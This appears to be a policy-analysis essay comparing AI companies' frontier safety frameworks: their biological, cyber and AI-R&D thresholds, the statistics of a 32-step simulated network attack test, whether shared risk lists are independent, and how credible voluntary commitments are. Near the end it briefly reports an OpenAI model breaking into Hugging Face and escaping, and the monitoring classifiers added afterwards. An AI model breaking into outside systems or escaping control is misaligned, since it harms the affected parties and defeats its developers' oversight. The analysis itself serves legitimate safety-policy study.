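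Other companies do not run these trials, and outsiders cannot replicate them. OpenAI has its own benchmark for troubleshooting laboratory work, which Anthropic and Google DeepMind have not adopted. OpenAI and Anthropic both use the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of questions about practical laboratory problems, on which the best models score about 52% and human experts about 22%. But this test covers only part of the work involved in making a weapon, and no company concluded that catastrophe was likely when models outscored the experts.

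The companies may also demand different amounts of evidence. OpenAI applied its biological threshold to GPT-5 as a precaution, without waiting for proof that the model had reached it, and Anthropic did the same with Claude Opus 4. Google DeepMind concluded in November 2025 that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached its level for CBRN weapons. An outsider cannot tell from these decisions whether Gemini 3 Pro was less capable than the other two models or whether Google DeepMind required stronger evidence before acting.

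Anthropic has found its own wording hard to apply. In the April 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.7, it said it was hard to be confident whether a model passed the lower biological threshold, and that on a very literal reading of the upper threshold, many existing models already gave "significant help" to people developing new weapons. Anthropic has since rewritten the upper threshold. A model now crosses it if a well-resourced team could use the model instead of having to recruit one of the few hundred leading specialists. The new wording is much clearer, but Anthropic says it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed the threshold.

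### Why biology has no common floor yet

Anterola and colleagues tried to replace the vague wording with a calculation. They divide a biological attack into six stages: planning, acquiring materials, enhancing the agent, formulating it, delivering it and evading detection. They calculate the attack's chance of success by multiplying the chances of completing each stage, given success at the earlier ones.

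A simplified version with three stages shows why it matters where a model helps. Suppose an attacker has a 50% chance of planning the attack correctly, then a 10% chance of making the agent, then a 2% chance of delivering it:

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.001, or 1 in 1,000

A model that made the planning perfect would double the overall chance to 2 in 1,000, while one that raised the chance of delivery from 2% to 20% would multiply the overall chance by ten. Many existing tests measure how much a model helps with planning and knowledge, but the hardest barriers are mostly physical or depend on practical skill.

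This is only partly reassuring. If an attacker has two independent ways to acquire materials, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 19%, so a calculation that considers only one route underestimates the danger. The paper also cites laboratory automation and biological design software as signs that some of the physical barriers are weakening.

There is still no usable minimum threshold for biological risk. Ideally, one would apply when simulations based on expert estimates show a large enough rise in the chance of a successful attack, such as a doubling at the 90th percentile of the simulated results. The rise would have to come from acquisition, formulation and delivery. But nobody has published estimates for these stages that experts across several companies accept, and the estimates can't be checked against past attacks because successful sophisticated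 biological attacks are almost unknown in modern times.

So two companies' statements that their models are below the biology threshold are not comparable, even though biology is the category that most companies name and the one whose thresholds are worded most alike. This is a serious problem for the second premise, which looked strongest for biology.

### Cyberattacks and the case of April 2026

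In cybersecurity, the companies' thresholds differ even in their wording. Anterola and colleagues consider OpenAI's High level and Google DeepMind's single level similar enough to harmonize, because both concern large-scale attacks on defended targets. OpenAI's Critical level has no equivalent at the other two companies. A model that can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, for example, would reach it. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* calls the High threshold vague and the Critical threshold extremely high. It also raises the worry that AI could make human hackers far more effective well before it automates their work.

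Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has no cyber threshold. Version 3.0 removed the older, undecided entry on cyber in February 2026, and the policy in force since July does not restore it.

The practical effect appeared in April 2026, when Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview on the 7th and OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on the 23rd. Testers had tried both models on a simulated corporate network developed by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates frontier models. An attacker needs 32 steps to take over the network. Each run was limited to 100 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. The table gives the results that Anterola and colleagues report for these models and an earlier one. The last column adds a 95% confidence interval for each success rate.

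| Model | Average steps completed | Full attacks completed | Plausible success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 16 of 32 | 0 of 10 | 0–31% |
| GPT-5.5 | 22 of 32 | 2 of 10 | 3–56% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 22 of 32 | 6 of 10 | 26–88% |

OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as High, introduced safeguards, launched a Trusted Access program and published its results. Mythos Preview completed more attacks than GPT-5.5 and, in the authors' judgement, also met OpenAI's definition of High. But it triggered nothing under Anthropic's policy, because that policy had no cyber threshold.

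Anthropic still released the model with protections. It treated Mythos Preview as having crossed its lower biological threshold. For such models, Anthropic says it will maintain filters that block dangerous output, controls on which users are exempt from those filters, continual searches for ways around them, and security for the weights. Securing the weights would hinder a thief who wanted the model for hacking as much as one who wanted it for biology. The required filters, however, address chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic could add cyber safeguards, but its policy did not require them.

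The contrast is also less clear on OpenAI's side than the paper suggests. Anterola and colleagues present GPT-5.5 as a case where the threshold worked as intended, because the model's result clearly crossed it and OpenAI responded. But Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025) reported that OpenAI was already planning as though each new model could reach High. Its models' scores on one set of hacking exercises had risen from 27% in August 2025 to 76% in November. OpenAI may therefore have applied the safeguards to GPT-5.5 as a standing precaution, regardless of how the model performed on AISI's network.

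### How much ten runs can show

AISI first reported 3 completions in 10 runs for Mythos Preview, then 6 in 10 in a later evaluation. The 2 in 10 for GPT-5.5 comes from OpenAI's own report. With so few runs, differences of this size are unsurprising. If GPT-5.5 had completed a third attack, the range of plausible success rates would have moved only from 3–56% to 7–65%.

The gap between 2 and 6 is weak evidence that Mythos Preview is the better attacker. If the two models were equally able, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 17% of the time, according to Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples. Using the earlier count of 3 instead of 6 would leave almost no gap, and both models completed 22 steps on average. The case requires only that both models could complete the attack and that just one of the companies had a rule about it, so it does not depend on which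 model is better.

Anterola and colleagues propose a common floor based on this test. A company would have to strengthen its safeguards once a model's rate of full completion was distinguishable from zero, with the token budget and number of runs fixed in advance. A model crosses the floor if the lower end of its Clopper–Pearson interval, calculated with the same method as the last column of the table, is above zero. They want to prevent the verdict from depending on "a single noisy draw".

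Their rule does not prevent this, because it is equivalent to requiring at least one success. The lower end of the interval is exactly zero if a model never succeeds and above zero if it succeeds even once, since a model with no chance of success could not have succeeded. One completion in ten runs gives a lower end of about 0.25%, and one in a thousand gives a smaller but still positive value.

The verdict still depends heavily on luck. A model with a true success rate of 5% has a 40% chance of completing at least one attack in ten runs:

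1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.40

Two companies could test identical models and reach opposite verdicts. More runs would make a success more likely, so the number of runs affects how strict the floor is, as does the token budget. Performance on the network kept rising as models received more tokens, so a model that fails within 100 million tokens might succeed with more.

There is still a good argument for acting on one success, because a model does not complete 32 connected steps by accident. A single genuine completion shows that it has the ability, and chance mainly affects whether a limited test reveals it. On this view, the floor is a sensible precaution, but the confidence interval adds nothing to the case for it.

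A rule that really required more than one success would need a minimum rate. If the lower end of the interval had to exceed 5%, a model would need three completions in ten runs. GPT-5.5 would fall short with two and cross with three, while Mythos Preview would cross with either of its reported counts. The paper sets no such rate, to avoid having to defend a particular number, but under its floor a single run can determine whether a model crosses.

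### What the harm estimate rests on

The same paper estimates how much harm a model like Mythos Preview could add if anyone could buy access to it. The authors divide cybercrime into ten types and apply the expected-harm formula to each. For attacks on large firms' networks, including ransomware, they start from 50,000 attempts a year and assume that AI adds 10% more. They assign the added attempts a 60% chance of success, from the 6 completions out of 10, and assume a loss of $4 million each:

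5,000 × 0.60 × $4 million = $12 billion

All ten types total $67.9 billion a year. The paper compares this with the $1 billion figure in Senate Bill 53, although the law applies that figure to a single incident.

Most of the inputs are the authors' guesses, as they say. The total cost of cybercrime without AI, $500 billion a year, comes from an outside estimate with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% comes from the AISI network. The authors chose the number of attempts, the baseline chance of success and the loss for each type of crime so that the ten types would add up to $500 billion. They also chose how many attempts AI would add.

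Small changes in these choices have large effects. The calculation assumes that only the added attempts benefit from AI. If the attackers behind the original 50,000 attempts also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, the added harm for this one type of crime would be $32 billion instead of $12 billion. The paper also gives a second estimate of the overall chance of success, 8.4%, found by multiplying the chances of success at each stage of an attack. Using that estimate would reduce the $12 billion to about $1.7 billion. The paper acknowledges this sevenfold difference as an open problem.

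The paper then multiplies the total by a factor that depends on how the company releases the model. The multiplier is 1 for public access and 2 for published weights, because anyone could then remove the safeguards. For access limited to vetted customers, it is between 0.001 and 0.09, depending on how skilled the attackers are at posing as legitimate users. None of these multipliers has a source. The multiplier for vetted access lowers the estimate to $0.32 billion, well under the reference point, but auditors would have to measure how well the vetting works to confirm this.

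The conclusion about public access holds up better, since the estimate stays above $1 billion even with the lowest figure for the total cost of cybercrime. But the harm model has a different weakness as the basis for a threshold, because most of the $67.9 billion comes from phishing, fraud and simple malware. For a model that never completes the AISI attack, the estimate is still $49.9 billion. A regulator who acted on expected harm above $1 billion would therefore have to act on models below the proposed floor as well as those above it. This is why the floor could not depend on the dollar figures, and Anterola and colleagues say that it does not.

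The estimate also leaves out how AI helps defenders. If defensive AI cancelled 75% of the added harm from phishing, fraud and simple malware, the total would fall to $30.7 billion.

### Automated AI R&D and the rate of progress

The authors treat automated AI R&D differently because it does not lead to one particular kind of attack. All three companies have a threshold that concerns the speed of AI progress:

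- **OpenAI (Critical):** a model brings about a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time it took in 2024, and keeps this up for "several months".
- **Anthropic (version 3.2):** AI progresses at twice the expected rate, plausibly because of automation, so that one year brings two years' progress.
- **Google DeepMind (version 3.0):** people have used the model to accelerate AI development, and progress is substantially faster than historical rates.

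OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds look different, but Anterola and colleagues show that they can amount to the same thing. One can measure the extra progress as the increase in speed multiplied by the time it lasts. Five times the normal speed for three months gives

(5 − 1) × 0.25 years = 1 year of extra progress

and twice the normal speed for a year gives

(2 − 1) × 1 year = 1 year of extra progress

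The match depends on reading "several months" as three months. If the phrase means six, OpenAI's threshold requires two years of extra progress, twice as much as Anthropic's. The match also depends on both companies using the same baseline rate of progress, but OpenAI uses the rate in 2024, while Anthropic previously used the rate from 2018 to 2024.

The proposed floor is progress at five times the earlier trend for at least three months. The proposal measures progress with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score, and tests the rule on Mythos Preview, whose score Anthropic had put at 161. Claude Opus 4.5 had scored 145 when it came out 134 days earlier, so Anthropic's models had improved at a rate of about 43.6 points a year. That is 2.7 times the earlier trend of about 16.4 points a year, well below the floor.

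This floor is the most practical of the proposals because outsiders can calculate it from published scores. But it tracks bursts of progress, so it can miss a sustained speedup. Suppose a company doubled its speed through automation and stayed at that speed for three years. It would gain three extra years of progress and cross Anthropic's threshold after the first year, but it would never cross the proposed floor. The two companies' thresholds are equivalent only for one particular combination of speed and duration.

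Benchmark scores also cannot show why progress sped up. A company might just have bought more computers. The paper argues that very fast progress could justify more caution whatever its cause, since every other risk would arrive sooner. The floor also measures only the progress that led to a model, which came before that model could help build the next one.

In its July 2026 update, Anthropic revised its threshold "to better track the threat model of concern". Progress must now be twice as fast as both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate Anthropic has observed without significant help from AI. A model can also cross the threshold if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. A harmonized rule based on the April wording would have been out of date by July.

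### Different responses to the same trigger

Even if the three companies agreed that a model had started to automate AI research, their commitments on how to respond would differ. OpenAI says it would halt further development until it had specified safeguards and security controls adequate for the Critical level. Google DeepMind requires safeguards for external use and high-risk internal use, but explicitly not for further development. It must also be satisfied that the weights are secure. Anthropic plans ambitious security research, closer monitoring of its own development work, and reports reviewed by at least one outside expert. It also describes stricter measures for the whole industry, but says it cannot commit to following them unilaterally.

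The companies' cyber rules differ in a similar way. Once a model reaches the High level, OpenAI requires protection against a misaligned model before large-scale use inside the company. Google DeepMind requires measures against misuse only when it deploys a model externally. A powerful hacking model that employees used for months before release would need additional safeguards under OpenAI's rule but might not under Google DeepMind's.

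A developer's response can also depend on its rivals. When Google DeepMind decides whether a model's remaining risk is acceptable, it may take into account that other public models are equally capable and have few safeguards, since its own release would then add little risk. OpenAI allows itself a similar adjustment on stricter terms. According to the Frontier Model Forum's summary, OpenAI must rigorously confirm that the overall risk of severe harm does not meaningfully rise, publicly acknowledge the change, and keep stronger safeguards than the competitor. Under both policies, the same trigger might require weaker safeguards after a rival releases a similar model with few of its own.

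### Whether thresholds should be the same

The Frontier Model Forum accepts some of this variation. Its *Risk Taxonomy* report explains that companies assess and reduce risk differently because they develop and deploy models in different contexts. A company that publishes its model's weights cannot take them back, while one that sells access through its own servers can watch for misuse and cut users off. Meta, for example, bases a model's risk level on how it plans to release the model. The Forum also advises companies to write their own cyberattack scenarios.

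The current state of the science is another reason not to set a common threshold too soon. Models now solve about 93% of Cybench, a set of hacking exercises that several companies have used, so a common threshold tied to it would no longer distinguish among the strongest models. If every company had to use the same poor test, they would also all miss the same dangers. With different tests, some companies might catch dangers that others miss.

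Anterola and colleagues can accept much of this. Their floor is a minimum, so companies can add tests and adopt stricter rules. Their method also treats public access, vetted access and published weights separately. Differences in deployment can justify different safeguards for the same ability, but they do not explain why two companies should measure that ability against different baseline years, or why one of them should have no threshold for it.

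The main worry is competition. If outsiders cannot compare thresholds, a company can adopt a weak one and still claim to meet the same standard as its rivals, which then come under pressure to weaken theirs. The companies recognise part of this problem. Google DeepMind says its measures will protect society effectively only if all relevant organisations provide similar protection. Anthropic warns that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may be very different from another's, and would prefer third parties to decide which safety arguments are adequate.

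The Forum is also open to harmonization. It says that baselines would benefit from common industry practices, and that the Frontier Model Forum's members might usefully agree on what counts as "significant" uplift. The remaining disagreement is mostly about when to harmonize, which depends on the risk. For cyberattacks, a repeatable test already exists, and companies could adopt a common trigger now if they accepted that a single success might set it off. For automated AI R&D, they could start publishing comparable measurements of progress while they debate the right multiple. For biological weapons, a numerical floor would require estimates that nobody has yet produced, but the companies could at least choose the same baseline year and run the same trials.

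## What agreement on a list of risks is evidence of

Eleven of the twelve companies with a framework list biological or chemical weapons as a risk, although they set different thresholds and run different tests. The argument's third premise is that they agree because each company judged the risks independently, and a simple calculation shows how much the argument depends on this premise.

### How much four listings prove

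Suppose an outsider starts at even odds that a risk is serious. A company lists the risk with probability 0.8 if it is serious and 0.4 if it is not. A listing is therefore twice as likely when the risk is serious, and each independent listing doubles the odds. Four of them raise the odds from 1:1 to 16:1:

16 / (16 + 1) ≈ 94%

Now suppose one company studied the risk and the other three copied its list. The outsider has seen only one independent judgement, so the odds are 2:1 and the probability is about 67%, and eight more copies would not change either figure.

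Outsiders rarely know which of these happened. If there is a 50% chance that all four companies used one source and a 50% chance that they worked independently, the probability of seeing four listings is

- if the risk is serious: 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.8⁴ ≈ 0.605
- if it is not: 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.4⁴ ≈ 0.213

The probability that the risk is serious is then 0.605 / (0.605 + 0.213), or about 74%. This is much closer to 67% than to 94%, because four matching lists are also a sign of copying.

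A listing that the law requires is even weaker evidence that a risk is serious, because the company would include the risk either way. The lawmakers' judgement can count as one source of evidence, but companies' compliance adds nothing to it.

Each independent omission also changes the odds that a risk is serious. With the same numbers, a company leaves out a serious risk with probability 0.2 and a minor one with probability 0.6, so each omission divides those odds by three. Nobody has measured these probabilities for real companies, but the calculation shows why the number of separate judgements behind the lists matters.

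### Five explanations and their predictions

AI developers may list the same risks because they discovered the same dangers separately, took advice from the same researchers, copied one another, included what regulators asked for, or chose risks that suit their interests. Their documents would look different under each explanation.

| Explanation | Timing | Wording | Omissions | Later changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
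| Independent discovery | Each list follows the company's own research | Differs between companies | Differ, for reasons the company can give | Follow new evidence |
| Shared advisers | Lists follow the same outside research | Same ideas in different sentences | The same blind spots | Several companies change course at about the same time |
| Copying | Later lists follow a rival's | Distinctive phrases recur | Followers omit what the leader omits | Followers track the leader |
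| Regulation | Changes cluster around legal deadlines | Matches the legal text | Whatever the law leaves optional | Follow changes in the law |
| Self-interest | Categories disappear when they become costly | Vague where precision would be expensive | Dangers that implicate the company itself | Thresholds weaken as models approach them |

Several explanations can be true at once, and they can account for different parts of the same document.

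### The lists before the laws

The core of the list is older than the laws. When METR first compared the three company policies then available, in August 2024, their thresholds already concerned biological weapons, cyberattacks, autonomous replication and automated AI R&D. The EU Code followed in July 2025 and California's law took effect in January 2026, so legal duties cannot explain why the first companies chose these risks. The Seoul commitments of May 2024 came earlier but did not list risks.

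Shared sources better explain the agreement, and the companies acknowledge them. OpenAI says its approach draws on METR's original proposal and industry best practices, and that it takes feedback from academics, the Frontier Model Forum, the US government and the European Commission. Google DeepMind cites texts by the UK government, METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and the Forum in one footnote.

Some of the wording also points to a common source. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five company frameworks with international standards for managing risk. It notes that Meta considers a risk only if it is plausible, catastrophic, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI's criteria are nearly the same, except that it also requires a risk to be measurable. Two companies are unlikely to have arrived at "net new" and "instantaneous or irremediable" separately.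 One may have borrowed from the other, or both from somebody else.

The companies' lists still differ. OpenAI tracks automated AI R&D as a separate risk, while Meta does not. OpenAI also dropped persuasion from its list in the same year that Google DeepMind added manipulation. If the companies had merely copied a list, they would have no reason to differ like this, so they must have used some judgement of their own.

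The decisions to downgrade autonomous replication, by Anthropic in October 2024 and OpenAI six months later, are harder to interpret. Both companies may have learned the same thing from their own work or heard it from the same researchers, or one may have followed the other. Their short published explanations fit all three possibilities.

Ziosi and her co-authors also found that the frameworks rarely describe how a company searches for risks. International standards such as ISO 31000 set out a procedure for finding risks without prescribing a list, while the frameworks mostly start from a fixed list. Meta is a partial exception, since it describes threat modelling and workshops with outside experts. Other companies may search for risks privately, but outsiders cannot count an undisclosed search as evidence that a company identified its risks independently.

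### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI is the clearest test of the regulatory explanation because it keeps two lists. Its Preparedness Framework sets out the risks it chose to track. On 28 May 2026 the company added a Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" for how it manages the most serious risks.

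| Preparedness Framework | Frontier Governance Framework | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | CBRN | Adds nuclear and radiological threats, but the upper tiers describe only biological and chemical ones |
| Cybersecurity | Cyber offence | Upper tiers close to the existing High and Critical thresholds |
| AI self-improvement | Loss of control | Adds deception and unauthorised action, in tiers OpenAI calls exploratory |
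| No category | Harmful manipulation | New heading with no tiers |

The four headings and much of the text below them are the Code's. The definition of CBRN risk shares about 30 consecutive words with the copy of the Code in Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, and the definition of cyber offence shares about as many. For loss of control, OpenAI combined two legal texts in one sentence. The opening, about the inability to direct, modify or shut down a model, follows the Code, and the closing reference to murder, assault, extortion and theft follows California's law.

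Regulation explains the headings, but most of the content comes from OpenAI's earlier work. The second and third CBRN tiers repeat the High and Critical thresholds of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework almost word for word, including the comparison with the tools of 2021.

The Code calls for measurable tiers for each risk a company identifies, and manipulation is always one of those risks. OpenAI had no earlier threshold for manipulation, and its published document doesn't define tiers for it. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and argues that monitoring after release may work better than testing before it. The document is a summary of the framework OpenAI maintains for the EU, so the full version may contain more. But the public text gives outsiders no reason to think OpenAI has changed its mind about persuasion since it dropped the category.

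The Code also gives examples of further risks for companies to draw on when they compile their lists, including economic security, privacy, the environment and concentration of power. OpenAI's document has a category for each of the four compulsory risks but none for these. OpenAI may have considered them and found them less serious, but the list would probably look the same if the legal minimum had determined it.

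The two frameworks define severe harm differently. The Frontier Governance Framework includes the figures from California's law, which are far lower than those in the Preparedness Framework.

### Anthropic's separate document and Google's single one

Anthropic published a compliance framework on 19 December 2025, five months before OpenAI did. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025) described Anthropic as the first major AI company to detail such plans. California's law took effect 13 days later, so the timing fits the regulatory explanation. In its announcement, Anthropic said its Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it.

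Anthropic (2026) also proposed to legislators in June that developers be required to test for four categories of risk. The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* lists them as biological weapons, large-scale discovery of cyber vulnerabilities, loss of control and automated AI R&D.

The table compares these lists with those of OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

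| Document | Biological or chemical | Nuclear or radiological | Cyber | Automated AI R&D | Loss of control or misalignment | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, voluntary policy (July 2026) | Yes | – | – | Yes | Yes | – |
| Anthropic, compliance framework (December 2025) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not named separately | Yes | – |
| Anthropic, proposal for a law (June 2026) | Biological | – | Yes | Yes | Yes | – |
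| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Yes | Studied | Yes | Yes | Studied | – |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Under loss of control | Yes | Heading only |
| Google DeepMind, single framework (April 2026) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The row for Anthropic's compliance framework is based on the company's announcement. Claude Mythos Preview met no cyber threshold in the Responsible Scaling Policy, but the compliance framework already had a system of tiers for its risk categories, which include cyber offence.

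Omissions are also difficult to interpret. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both list cyber risk, but Anthropic's voluntary policy omits it. If one reads only that policy from Anthropic, the odds are 2 × 2 × 1/3, or 4:3, which is a probability of 57%. If one also counts Anthropic's other two documents, all three companies name the risk and the probability rises to 89%, assuming they judged it independently. Anthropic evidently regards cyberattacks as a catastrophic risk, so their absence from one document is weak evidence of how dangerous it thinks they are.

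*Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an article by a writer at the research organisation GovAI, reports that Google has no separate compliance document. The article cautiously welcomes this on the grounds that separate documents are unnecessary. But having a single text makes it harder to tell which categories Google would have chosen without the law. Google added manipulation in September 2025, two months after the final Code, and the April 2026 version of its framework merged misalignment with automated AI R&D, leaving four domains that roughly correspond to the Code's four risks. That version also uses terms from the Code, such as "model-independent information" and "post-market monitoring".

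Google may have added manipulation to its list of risks because of its own research on the subject. The dates are not enough to tell, since companies could comment on drafts of the Code before it became final. OpenAI's two documents are more informative because outsiders can see what changed when the company wrote for regulators.

### How companies and regulators borrow from each other

Regulators did not develop their lists independently either. The people who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter say they worked through several rounds of feedback from AI companies, civil society and independent experts, and took international approaches into account. Anthropic says the frameworks the Code requires "build upon" its Responsible Scaling Policy.

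The same pattern appears in the United States. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison by the Washington research institute CSIS, concludes that the most demanding state bills failed to gain support, while more modest ones that match industry practice became law. California's law requires large developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices".

A company can now adopt the whole list without studying any of the risks. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) is a model text that any developer may copy freely, and it repeats the Code's four risks, often in the Code's words. METR drew it mainly from the Code and partly from its own survey of company policies. METR cautions that it does not represent what METR would recommend "absent regulatory requirements".

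If a new developer filled in this template, its list would match those in the EU Code and OpenAI's compliance framework, and much of the one in Google DeepMind's. A later survey could then record the developer as another company that had identified the same dangers. But the match would trace back to the same small group of companies and researchers, so an outsider should not treat it as further evidence about those dangers.

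### Whether the listed risks suit the companies

Some features of the lists fit the self-interest explanation. Risks from bioterrorists or hackers put the AI company in the role of protecting the public from criminals. Concentration of power, which could implicate the company's own leaders, is missing from all twelve frameworks. Anthropic removed its undecided entry on cyber from its voluntary policy in February 2026, less than two months before it released Mythos Preview.

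Other evidence fits badly with the idea that companies list only the risks that suit them. Loss of control and automated AI R&D each appear on several lists, though the companies themselves create these dangers. Anthropic kept cyber risk in its compliance framework and later asked for a legal duty to test for it, which suggests it was not avoiding the subject. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra, so a safety policy can stop a company from making an important release.

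The companies also have different political interests. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025) reports that Meta lobbied against SB 1047, a California safety bill, in 2024 and opposed New York's RAISE Act through affiliated groups in 2025. Meta argued that the California bill's risk assessments and licensing were overly broad. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, a later California bill. Yet both companies list biological weapons as a catastrophic risk, so a shared plan to use that danger to argue for regulation, or to form the cartel some critics allege, cannot easily explain the overlap.

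Self-interest better explains why some risks are missing from the list than why others are on it. AI developers gain little from inventing a biological threat that could delay their own products, but they have good reason not to investigate dangers that would lead outsiders to question who should control the technology.

### Evidence from outside the companies

Lists by outsiders could supply the independence that company lists lack, but many of the same people worked on the International AI Safety Report and the EU Code. Yoshua Bengio, who leads the report, was also one of the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, title page). Ziosi was a vice-chair. Their independence from the companies is valuable, but the report and the Code are connected judgements.

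The International AI Safety Report still shows what the companies leave out. Its first full edition, in January 2025, covered biological and chemical attacks, cyberattacks, manipulation of public opinion and loss of control. It also covered harm to workers, loss of privacy and the concentration of the AI market in a few firms. The researchers had a broader remit than the companies, and they included the main dangers on the companies' lists as well as several that the companies omit.

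The European Systemic Risk Board (2026), which monitors threats to the European Union's financial system and does not build AI models, offers some further support on cyber risk. On 25 June 2026, it issued a formal warning about systemic cyber risks from frontier models. However, the warning came eleven weeks after the release of Mythos Preview, and if the Board relied on what AI companies had disclosed about their models, its judgement is only partly independent of theirs.

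Test results are better evidence of a risk than more lists that include it, because a test can also produce evidence against the risk. For example, Mythos Preview completed attacks on the AI Security Institute's simulated network, which supports including cyberattacks as a category regardless of who listed them first.

METR lists assessments of biological weapons risk by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and RAND, an American research institute. OpenAI reported that its research tool Deep Research, before safeguards, was "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats. Independent discovery would involve separate tests like these by separate teams. The tests support the category more than shared wording could, although they do not establish how many novices would succeed in a laboratory.

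The third premise therefore holds better for some risks than for others. It is strongest for biological weapons and cyberattacks, where outsiders have evidence besides the lists. Several companies chose to include automated AI R&D before any law required it, although they had read much of the same research. Companies have added loss of control to compliance documents faster than they have settled on thresholds for it. Agreement on manipulation is the weakest evidence, because OpenAI had rejected the category before listing it in a document written to meet legal duties.

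### What a shared list is useful for

Risk categories can be useful even if companies did not develop them independently. Shared categories let people compare companies, even if they give no new reason to believe that a danger is real.

AI developers and safety engineers in other industries do not yet use terms in the same way. Ziosi and colleagues explain that in risk-management standards, "risk evaluation" means comparing the results of an analysis with the level of risk an organisation has decided to accept. AI developers use "evaluation" for a test of a model. A company could therefore truthfully report that it had completed its evaluations without having decided whether the results were acceptable, and a reader from another industry might think it had done both.

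In aviation, a catastrophic failure is one that prevents continued safe flight and landing, and the accepted limit is less than one per billion flight hours, or roughly one in 114,000 years of continuous flying. Every manufacturer has to meet that limit, which is possible because they all use the same definition. AI companies would need common definitions before they could start collecting comparable accident records.

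Shared categories also make it easier for companies to collaborate on testing. The Code recognises the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure, and it allows companies to use joint forecasts when estimating how soon a model will reach a higher risk tier. If two companies run the same test under the same conditions, an outsider can compare their models, and a surprising result at one company can prompt the other to recheck its own.

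Shared risk categories also make it easier for developers to exchange threat information. Suppose one developer blocks a group that has been using its model to plan attacks on water systems, and the group moves to a second developer. A warning is more useful if both companies mean the same thing by "a cyberattack on critical infrastructure" and know which team should receive it.

A common list also makes gaps visible. Before May 2026, a reader could see the absence of manipulation from OpenAI's framework as a decision about scope. Now OpenAI has a heading for manipulation but no tiers under it, while three other risks have tiers, so anyone can ask when OpenAI will add them.

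When companies share a list of risks, they may all overlook the same unlisted danger. One partial remedy is to test without a fixed target. The Code, as quoted in Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025), says that evaluations should include open-ended testing to find unexpected behaviour. Such tests can reveal a danger that nobody thought to list, but the company must then be willing to add it.

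## What makes a voluntary promise credible

The argument's fourth premise is that a company that has named a trigger will act on it even when doing so would hurt its interests. Readers cannot tell from a framework's text whether this is true, because a company that intends to break its promises can publish the same words as one that intends to keep them. Economists have studied this problem since the 1970s by looking at what a person gives up to make a statement and what happens to that person if it proves false.

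### Cheap talk, costly signals and binding commitments

Cheap talk is communication that requires no sacrifice from the sender and that nobody can enforce. Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled it in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982). In their model, a sender who knows something that a receiver does not chooses a message, and the receiver then decides what to do. They showed that the receiver can learn something if the two sides want similar things, but that the messages become less precise as their interests diverge.

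A version of their standard example fits a safety report. Suppose a developer knows how dangerous its model is on a scale from 0 to 1, while the public knows only that every value is equally likely. The public wants safeguards as strong as the danger. The company wants them weaker by an amount b, because safeguards cost money. If b is 0.1, even the most informative reporting that the public can believe has just two grades, "low" and "high", and the company reports "high" only when the danger exceeds

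0.5 + 2b = 0.7

The cut-off rises from 0.9 at b = 0.2 to 1 at b = 0.25. At that point the company reports "low" whatever it knows, so the public learns nothing from the report.

The promises that AI companies made to the White House in 2023 are weak evidence that a company is careful, because a careless company could have signed just as easily. Fifteen leading companies accepted eight commitments, according to *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), including duties to make products safe before release and to earn public trust. The first round covered only models more powerful than the industry's best at the time, so signing did not oblige any company to change a product already on sale. Some promises, such as publishing reports on what models can do, were easier to check because anyone can see when a company publishes nothing.

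A costly signal is more informative. *Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) explained how education could reveal ability even if it taught nothing. Suppose an able worker is worth 2 to an employer and a less able one is worth 1. A year of study costs the able worker 0.5 and the less able worker 1. If employers pay 2 to anyone with a year and a half of study and 1 to everyone else, the able worker spends 0.75 to gain 1. The less able worker would have to spend 1.5 for the same gain, and so does not study. The signal works because it costs more for people who lack the quality, so even a large expense reveals nothing if everyone finds it equally worthwhile.

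OpenAI's new monitoring may be a costly signal. After one of its models broke into Hugging Face, the company began running classifiers on every token its most capable models produce, aiming to raise an alert within 30 minutes of worrying activity. Constantin reported that this adds roughly 20% to the computing required. OpenAI also gave up income when it held back GPT-6.1 Astra.

Even a company that cared only about its image might pay for these expensive measures after a public breach, to keep its customers and avoid new laws. The 20% figure also comes from OpenAI itself. The monitoring was not running on the model that escaped because, according to OpenAI's chief scientist, the company had underestimated what the model could do. The spending is therefore better evidence of what OpenAI will pay after an accident than of what it would have paid to prevent one.

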